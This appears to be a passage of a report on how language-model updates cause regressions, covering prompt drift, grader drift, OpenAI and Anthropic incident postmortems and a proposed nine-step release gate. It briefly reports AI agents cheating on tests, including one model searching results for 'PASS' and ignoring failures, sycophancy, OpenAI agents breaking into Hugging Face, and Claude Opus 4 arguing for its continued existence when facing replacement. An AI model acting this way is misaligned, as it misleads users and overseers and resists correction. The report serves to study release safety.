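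Prompts can also depend on model behaviour that they don't ask for. Suppose a shop's prompt for product descriptions sets no word limit. The old model happens to keep them under 100 words, but the new one writes 200. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance fell in 22.9% of the combinations of prompt and requirement. Among requirements that the prompt left out, 5.9% had a drop of more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for requirements that it stated. Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list got longer.

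*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio runs a set of test tasks on each new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until all the tasks pass. It then tests its current workload and adds any new failures to the set. Tursio's first change of model took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

Customers who put off the work may have to do it in a hurry when the company withdraws the old model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source applications handled such withdrawals. Some stopped with an error message, which made the fault obvious. But in 14 of the 180 model changes that the researchers checked by hand, the application hid the error. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In other cases, the replacement model rejected settings that the old one had accepted, so changing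 the model's name in the code wasn't enough.

### Automated graders after an update

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines how updating a language model changes the grades it gives. The researchers had successive versions of several models grade, from 0 to 3, how well passages of text answered search queries. They gave every version the same two prompts. One asked directly for a grade, and the other had the model check the passage against a list of questions. They compared the resulting grades with those of human assessors.

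| Update | Prompt | Exact agreement with people, 2019 queries | Correct grades lost, 2019 and 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 55.8% → 35.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Question list | 39.0% → 45.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Direct | 42.7% → 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Question list | 44.8% → 52.2% | 11.5% |
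| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Direct | 45.0% → 46.7% | 2.3% |

The 28.0% in the first row must be a share of all grades, not of the older model's correct grades, as Yu and colleagues describe it. Under their description, the lost grades would be only about 16% of all grades, too few to explain the 21-point fall in overall agreement. The update therefore lost nearly half of the grades the older model had got right. Yet the same update improved agreement when the prompt used a question list, so a company can't tell from the model alone whether its grader will get better or worse.

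Yu and colleagues also looked for the causes, using the Gemini Flash models. With the direct prompt, the newer model most often gave too much weight to one detail of the passage, and 4.6% of the losses came from replies in the wrong format. With the question list, 18.3% of the losses occurred when the model assessed the passage correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under test, sorted the errors into these categories. The researchers checked 50 of the errors by hand and agreed with its classifications.

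### Kinds of drift that accuracy scores leave out

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Flattery and similar behaviour appeared in about 21% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 35.5% of GPT-4o's and about 21% of GPT-5.4's. The share of replies that encouraged delusions also rose and then fell, from 32.3% to 50.3% to 15.6%. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would have seen GPT-5.4 as a great improvement, even though its rate of flattery was about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

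The excerpts came from conversations that had already gone badly, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The grader, GPT-5.1, used instructions that had produced grades matching human labels only 78% of the time in earlier work. Kirgis and colleagues, who used human graders, also found less flattery in ChatGPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one flattering remark per reply.

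GPT-4 answered 97.6% of Chen and colleagues' opinion questions in March 2023 and 22.1% in June. Over the same period, the success rate of a well-known trick for getting round its safety training fell from 78% to 31% on sensitive questions. The two changes may have had a common cause, but a customer who ran opinion surveys would have noticed only the loss of answers. GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, largely because it stopped explaining why it wouldn't answer.

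Two models can be equally accurate but give very different numbers of false answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. In October, it reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the first would give about 24 false answers and the second about two at these rates. The rates compare two companies' models, not successive versions of one. The nearest comparison between versions is the rise in fabricated facts that OpenAI found between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

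*Cheating on tasks.* An agent can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work, which raises any score that counts only passes. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results, too, mainly compare companies. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, but the two Gemini models may differ in more than age.

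Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that models with similar overall scores can differ widely in practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on its index, which combines many benchmarks. But Astra scored 17 points lower when Epoch's staff graded both models by hand on tasks from their own jobs. Two versions from one company probably have more in common than these rival products do, but the index could also miss a difference between versions.

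*Long conversations.* Most benchmarks test models with one question at a time. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few turns and ChatGPT-5 mostly towards the end, when the simulated user was further into the delusion.

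*Languages and groups of people.* Fan and colleagues included BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. Qwen's score on it rose from 40.7% to 65.0%, then fell to 43.0% a generation later. BBQ measures how a model treats the people in a question, not how well it serves different groups of users. There is even less research on how drift differs between languages, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work. An average can hide such drift. If 2% of a service's conversations are in Swahili and accuracy in Swahili falls by 10 points, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points.

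### Searching for differences nobody expected

All these tests require somebody to decide in advance what to measure. Some newer methods instead generate candidate differences by comparing the output of two models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one that needs only the models' replies. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, another language model lists how the two replies differ. Software groups similar differences together, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model adds more warnings". The method then checks which model shows the behaviour in most of the group's differences.

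The paper compares this plain-language approach with a method that runs both sets of replies through a third model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the third model's internal activity into simpler features, then shows which features are active more often for one model's replies than for the other's. The plain-language approach was competitive, and customers can use it without access to a model's internals.

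*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. It found very specific differences, such as in the word "were" in phrases like "if you were" and in exclamation marks after emotional statements. Few people would think to test for these differences, but most users wouldn't care about them. OpenAI's automated search is a better example of finding something that matters, because it would have caught calculator hacking before release.

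Companies can also compare the models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a network that learns a shared set of features from both models and identifies the features that only one model has. The method works for models with different designs, so a company could use it when a new version has a new base model. The paper presents it as a first step in finding "unknown unknowns", which researchers must then confirm in other ways.

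Any difference found between versions needs to be confirmed on new prompts, because a search through hundreds of possible differences will find some by chance. A search of 1,000 prompts will usually miss rare faults, because even if one example turns up, it won't be enough to form a group.

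## Incident reports from AI services

Outside researchers can detect that a model has changed, but they can rarely find out why. After an update goes badly wrong, the company that runs the model sometimes publishes an account of what it changed, which tests the change passed and how the fault was discovered. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts since 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

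OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement about the update.

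The update combined several changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while signals based on what users like give them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change gives the user signals 20% of the total weight, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.82. If a second change raises that weight to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.80, and training will make flattery more common.

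ECMWF tests its forecasting system after each merge partly to catch bad combinations like this. OpenAI tested its combined model too, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Without a test for sycophancy, adding the changes one at a time wouldn't have helped much.

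The tests that OpenAI did run, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update rather than hold it back on that impression alone, and a week later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

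Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported a more specific warning, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In the Times article, republished as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said a candidate called HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway, according to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder.

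The difference matters for anyone designing a release process. If the newspaper is right, one of OpenAI's checks found the fault and the decision-makers ignored it, so more tests alone wouldn't have prevented the release. In its own account, OpenAI puts more of the blame on gaps in the tests.

The rollback didn't remove the problem completely either. The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored, from March, was sycophantic too.

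### What OpenAI did about its promises

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, even if the A/B test looked good. It would give more weight to expert testers, improve its other tests, and check more closely whether models follow its Model Spec, the public document that describes how they should behave. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its release. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

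OpenAI acted fastest on sycophancy itself. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

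Training a model against a grader can raise its scores from that grader by more than the model actually improves. If OpenAI used similar graders in training and testing, these figures could be too favourable. But the human graders in Kirgis and colleagues' tests also found an improvement, so at least part of it is probably real.

Tests for related problems took longer. GPT-5 entered service before OpenAI had release tests for emotional reliance, or for how the model replies to people who show signs of delusions or mania. The company later built both tests and ran them on the version of 15 August as well as on an update of 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these shares of acceptable replies:

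| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, and the gains look larger than they would on a neutral sample. Still, OpenAI had put the August version through its release process without measuring these weaknesses. The October update also seems to have slightly raised the rate of false answers, from 49% to 52% on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions. The rise is roughly 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

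The promise to block releases was harder to apply in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of GPT-5.6. In simulated conversations about self-harm, acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so unacceptable replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports this as a statistically significant regression. The company released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online tests, and it promised to investigate why the two tests disagreed.

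This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 commitment to block a release on indirect evidence even when the A/B test looked good. The decision may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI makes the simulated users deliberately difficult, and the new model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen to provoke them. Blocking the model would have kept that improvement from users. But only a small share of conversations concern self-harm, so an online test has to be very large to detect a change in them, and OpenAI gave no figures for the online result.

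OpenAI has done better on communication. The August 2026 document covers an incremental update, compares it with the May and June versions of its predecessor, and reports where the update did worse. But its table of contents lists no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to track sycophancy scores from one version to the next.

By September 2026 OpenAI also had tests that could stop its own staff from using a model. The company had tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and to go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

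### A habit that spread from one version to the next

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" became 52% more common. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and when OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include the word in the check. No test score had fallen, and the increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

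The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did. The reward signal used to train this personality had favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

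During training, the habit also grew in replies without the Nerdy personality, at nearly the same relative rate. According to OpenAI, training a model to talk a certain way in one setting can change how it talks in others. The company also uses some of its models' replies as examples in later training, which reinforces any habits in those replies.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction not to mention them to Codex, its coding tool.

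Goblins do little harm, but a more serious fault could spread from a rarely used setting in the same way.

### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its replies worse, although the neural networks had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains each fault.

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company divided work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users could get one poor reply after another while most noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using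 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or to make obvious syntax errors in code.

The third affected how the software picks the next word from the model's probabilities. Normally it discards the least likely words and picks one of the rest at random. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and shares the other 5% among several words, the software should nearly always pick "Paris". The faulty software sometimes dropped the most likely word, so Claude wrote one of the others instead.

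Anthropic had worked around a similar error in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected what they took to be the cause, which was that different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which word was most likely. They then removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly. A correct repair had also exposed another error in GFS version 15.

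Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small group. None of them stopped these changes. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked much like the usual ones, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

Several things hid the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer may still be right. The symptoms differed between platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company also acknowledged relying too much on noisy tests. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, the fault would have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points in early August, a drop that the noise in an ordinary benchmark could easily hide. A test that ran on correctly configured servers wouldn't have shown any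 drop.

Anthropic removed the setting behind the stray characters after eight days. It undid the word-picking change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. The routing repair reached all of Anthropic's own services by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved the next day, although Amazon's cloud platform was still receiving the routing repair.

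The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second account of reduced quality, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It describes three changes to the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code.

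On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because some users had waited so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change inside the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Its tests had measured the loss in quality correctly, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

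The change of 26 March contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It repeated itself and used its tools oddly. The bug also seems to have used up customers' allowances faster than normal.

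This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Afterwards, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how many others such a review would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

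The third change, made on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss in performance. When it later removed the prompt's instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

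The live testing that Anthropic had promised in 2025 might not have caught these faults. They didn't affect the API, so tests run directly against the API would have missed them. A weather centre would have a similar gap in its testing if it checked its forecasts but never opened the files that users receive.

Anthropic's new promises deal with this more directly. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers, and it will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits the system prompt. It will give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial and release them more gradually.

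Users' complaints were essential to finding the faults of both 2025 and 2026, but complaints also follow updates with no known fault. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects posts from the forum Hacker News on 1 and 2 September 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some paying users called the new models a step backwards, and others defended them. One user complained that an Opus model had searched its test results for the word "PASS" and overlooked the tests that failed. An anonymous site's selection of forum posts can't show whether any of these models had got worse. To learn from complaints, a company needs to know how many it normally gets after a release.

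### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

An update can also upset users when it has no technical fault. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. According to the data company Surge AI, GPT-5 did better on benchmarks, but some users found it stiff and robotic and missed GPT-4o, which had seemed more human. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

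OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move important tasks, such as coming up with creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. ChatGPT users at first had no overlap between the old and new models, whereas the US National Weather Service had planned months of overlap for GFS version 15.1.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The share was probably higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Programs could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other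 ChatGPT models* gives 11 March as the date GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT, only about four months after its launch.

The complaints and OpenAI's quick reversal show that some people cared a great deal about one model's manner, but not how many depended on it or whether it was good for them. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for people-pleasing, and some users attached to it may have valued the same trait OpenAI had been trying to reduce since April. GPT-4o had also done badly in Moore and colleagues' tests on delusions. A company therefore can't treat everything users miss as a regression to repair, though it can give them time to adjust.

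### What the companies' own reports leave out

The times in this table run from the start of each problem:

| Incident | What changed | Checks it passed | What revealed it | Time to repair | Promise or later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals and other training changes | Offline tests, A/B test | User feedback, monitoring | 5 days | Block releases over behaviour |
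| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Older models removed | Benchmarks | User complaints | 1 day | 15 days' notice before GPT-4o's final retirement |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Serving software | Benchmarks, spot checks, small first release | User complaints | 8 days to 6 weeks | Continuous tests on live systems |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Reward for one personality | No test score fell | Users and staff | 4 months to withdraw the personality; GPT-5.5 still affected | New tools for auditing behaviour |
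| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default setting, stored reasoning, system prompt | Code reviews, software tests, staff use | User complaints, then wider tests | 4 days to 5 weeks | Broad tests for every prompt change |

Users noticed all of these problems, which is probably one reason the companies explained them. A company has much less reason to write about a fault that nobody has mentioned, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it doesn't usually publish so much technical detail. Incident reports therefore probably omit faults that users can't see. For example, the rise in fabricated facts with GPT-5.4 became public through OpenAI's replay research.

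Readers also can't tell from the reports how often updates go wrong. OpenAI rolled back one of about five major updates to GPT-4o, but this isn't a reliable failure rate, because the March version stayed in service although it was reportedly sycophantic too, and nobody outside the company knows how many smaller changes it made to prompts and serving software. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote all the accounts behind the table, so readers can't use the table to tell whether other companies have fewer faults or only publish less about them.

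Companies decide for themselves what counts as a fault. In its 2026 account, Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, yet in March it had knowingly accepted slightly worse results to shorten waits. Anthropic evidently sees this as a poor trade-off, but a customer whose code got worse might well call it a deliberate downgrade.

The evidence for the stated causes also varies. The evidence about the Claude Code prompt is fairly strong, because Anthropic removed individual lines and measured the effect. OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes to GPT-4o had combined badly, but reported no experiment that removed them one at a time.

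Customers often have even less information during an incident. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice posted on 27 October 2026, listed three affected parts of the company's API. Eight minutes later, it still gave no cause. A customer whose program had just started giving worse answers couldn't tell from the notice whether OpenAI had changed the model or the serving software, or whether the fault was in the customer's own code.

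## What an acceptance gate for language model updates would require

OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but they could only advise, and the company released it anyway. A gate needs good tests, as well as rules for who decides on a release and which results must block it.

### Who can stop a release

At ECMWF, people who didn't build the candidate help decide whether it goes into service. In their 2017 account, Buizza and colleagues describe a working group that manages the last 8 to 12 months of each cycle. One of its two chairs comes from the research department, which builds the candidate, and the other from the forecast department, which will run it. The group advises ECMWF's directors on whether the cycle is ready, and the directors decide. (According to the 2018 account, the forecast department makes the final decision.) A team in the forecast department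 also evaluates the candidate independently of the developers. Its analysts have a report on the research test results, so they can check whether the live results agree.

The US centre formally hears from its evaluators before it approves an upgrade. For GFS version 16, evaluators had until 28 September 2020 to send in recommendations. The developers briefed a change board two days later, and the director's office approved the upgrade on 5 October. The Ocean Prediction Center had opposed the new wave forecasts. The Environmental Modeling Center lists it among the presenters at the 5 October meeting, so it could put its case to the people making the decision, although they approved the upgrade anyway.

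Teams that run downstream systems also reported their results. According to Yang and Manikin, the team behind a system of airport forecasts made a "somewhat limited" check of temperature, wind, cloud height and visibility, and found nothing alarming. Of two hurricane models that start from GFS data, one predicted storm tracks better with version 16, while the other predicted them worse in the Atlantic. OpenAI's 2025 description of its release checks includes no equivalent step for customers' software.

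AI companies publish decision rules mainly for the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic requires extra approval when it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that a model adds little to risks that exist anyway, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, must then both approve the company's risk report.

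### Which updates companies test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties safeguards to what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. An update that makes Claude more flattering, or worse at Swahili, crosses neither threshold. The policy adds that one risk analysis might cover a broad category of models, so a developer needn't write one for each release. The policy is voluntary and deals only with catastrophic risks, so Anthropic may have other internal rules for ordinary updates.

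In 2025, OpenAI similarly tested for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. It had people try to provoke harmful behaviour only in frontier models and risky new products.

Both companies now seem to test more than these rules require, and they often compare the results with those of an older version. OpenAI did so for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 and for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before the company's own staff start using a model.

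It is much less clear what happens when a comparison shows that the new model is worse. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though unacceptable replies had tripled in simulated conversations about self-harm, and it had published no limit that this result would have exceeded. A fixed safety standard might not have prevented this, because a model that fell from 96.7% to 90.1% acceptable replies would still pass a 90% standard.

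### What the law requires when a model changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one, but the law doesn't require anyone to approve the update. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely determine which of their updates require a report.

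The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more of the companies that sign it. For each model in the most capable class, they have to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They have to revise the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training that makes the model more capable. If the company made the change on purpose, it has to finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed version. The code concerns large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation, so an update that made a chatbot somewhat more sycophantic would probably not trigger a reassessment, and an update that stopped an insurer's software from working certainly wouldn't.

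US rules for medical devices come closest to an acceptance gate. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be tested and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company might get permission to retrain its chest X-ray software on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed test. Updates that follow the plan need no new application, but an update that fails the test can't be released under it.

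The manufacturer therefore has to set the limit before it sees the results. But software for X-rays has one stated purpose, while people use a chatbot for almost anything, so no plan could list everything that mustn't get worse. An AI company could still write such a plan for a product with a narrow purpose, or for a few behaviours it especially wants to protect.

### A gate in nine steps

The table sets out a gate that an AI company could run with existing methods. The thresholds are illustrative, and a company would have to adjust them to its product and to the harm a failure could do.

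| Step | What the company does | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen candidate | Fixes the network, system prompt, tools and serving software together | Any repair that could change replies restarts the affected tests |
| 2. Fixed regression set | Asks both versions the same questions about five protected behaviours | With 95% confidence, a loss of less than 1 point on each, and less than 2 points against a year-old version |
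| 3. Replay | Has both versions answer 100,000 recent conversations | No serious fault becomes twice as common |
| 4. Shadow run | Sends the candidate copies of 1% of live requests for two weeks | Slowest replies at most 10% slower; at most one extra format error in 10,000 |
| 5. Expert review | Has seven people who didn't build the candidate use it | Two can hold the release for a week; four can block it |
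| 6. Notice | Gives customers the candidate to test, with a list of known losses | Four weeks, or three months if customers must change their software |
| 7. Staged release | Widens access in steps, choosing users at random | 1% for three days, 10% for four days, 50% for a week |
| 8. Rollback triggers | Watches for preset warning signs | If staff can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes, users return to the old version |
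| 9. Overlap | Keeps the old version available | 90 days after the full switch |

The freeze has to cover the whole product, because all three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were in the software around the model. If the company then fixes something, it should rerun the tests on the kind of case the fix affects, as the US centre eventually did with winter weather.

The regression set needs to be fairly large. By the earlier calculation, an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of meeting a 1-point margin with 5,300 questions. It would pass five such tests about a third of the time. Raising the chance of passing all five to 90% takes roughly 11,500 questions for each behaviour. The second limit in the table, which compares the candidate with a year-old version, stops small losses from adding up.

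A replay sample of 100,000 conversations suits moderately frequent faults. Suppose the old model commits a serious fault in 25 replies and the candidate in 50. By the coin-toss test, the gap is 25/√75, or 2.9 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. If the counts were 5 and 10, the gap would be only 1.3 standard deviations, and the company would need a larger sample.

Many of these steps use language models as graders, and a model might grade its own replacement unfairly, a problem weather centres don't have. In fictional tests described by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no ethical way to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's scaling policy also covers the possibility that AI systems used inside a company might manipulate evidence about their successors' safety. None of this shows that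 a model has ever marked down its replacement, but the model in service is a poor choice as the only judge of the candidate, and people should check a sample of its grades.

The rollback triggers also need a strict threshold, because frequent checks can produce many false alarms. A company that checks for ten faults every hour at the usual 5% significance level would get about 12 false alarms a day. With a threshold that chance would cross only once in 10,000 checks, it would get one about every six weeks. The 30-minute limit is based on a system that OpenAI built to monitor its own models. Fortune (2026) reported that the system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause that activity if they can't resolve the alert in time.

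Several steps can run at once. The regression tests and replay might take a week, and the shadow run and expert review another two. Customers' four weeks of notice could begin with the shadow run, and the two-week staged release would follow when the notice ends. The whole process would take about seven weeks, somewhat shorter than the average gap of roughly ten weeks between OpenAI's GPT-4o updates in 2024 and 2025.

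### What the gate would have caught

GPT-5.6 would have failed the second step if self-harm had been a protected behaviour, because its self-harm score fell by 6.6 points. OpenAI would then have had to explain the fall before release instead of promising to investigate afterwards.

The GPT-4o update is a harder case. Nobody was testing for sycophancy, so the regression set would have missed it, and only the expert review could have stopped the update. By OpenAI's account, the testers felt that something was slightly off but didn't name the fault. A rule requiring them to describe a specific fault would have let the update through. The proposed gate therefore lets two reviewers hold a release for a week on an impression alone, while others look for the cause. If the New York Times account is right, the testers could have named the fault and blocked the update outright.

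The gate would have done little about the Claude faults of August 2025, because they came from routine server changes, not from a change to the network. A company that ran all nine steps for every server change would get little done. It could instead put a few thousand fixed questions to the live service every day, though this check could still miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

### Version pinning and the end of old versions

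OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer both fixed model versions and names that switch to newer models over time (Digital Matters, *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working*, 2026). Choosing a fixed version, known as pinning, protects a customer from model changes only until the company retires that version.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. An earlier version promised at least six months, though a footnote qualified this. It also said each model would stay available until a given date, at least a year after launch. The business software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model, so 60 days would have left it little room for delay.

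Recent retirements differ in how much notice customers got and in what happens to a program that still asks for the old model:

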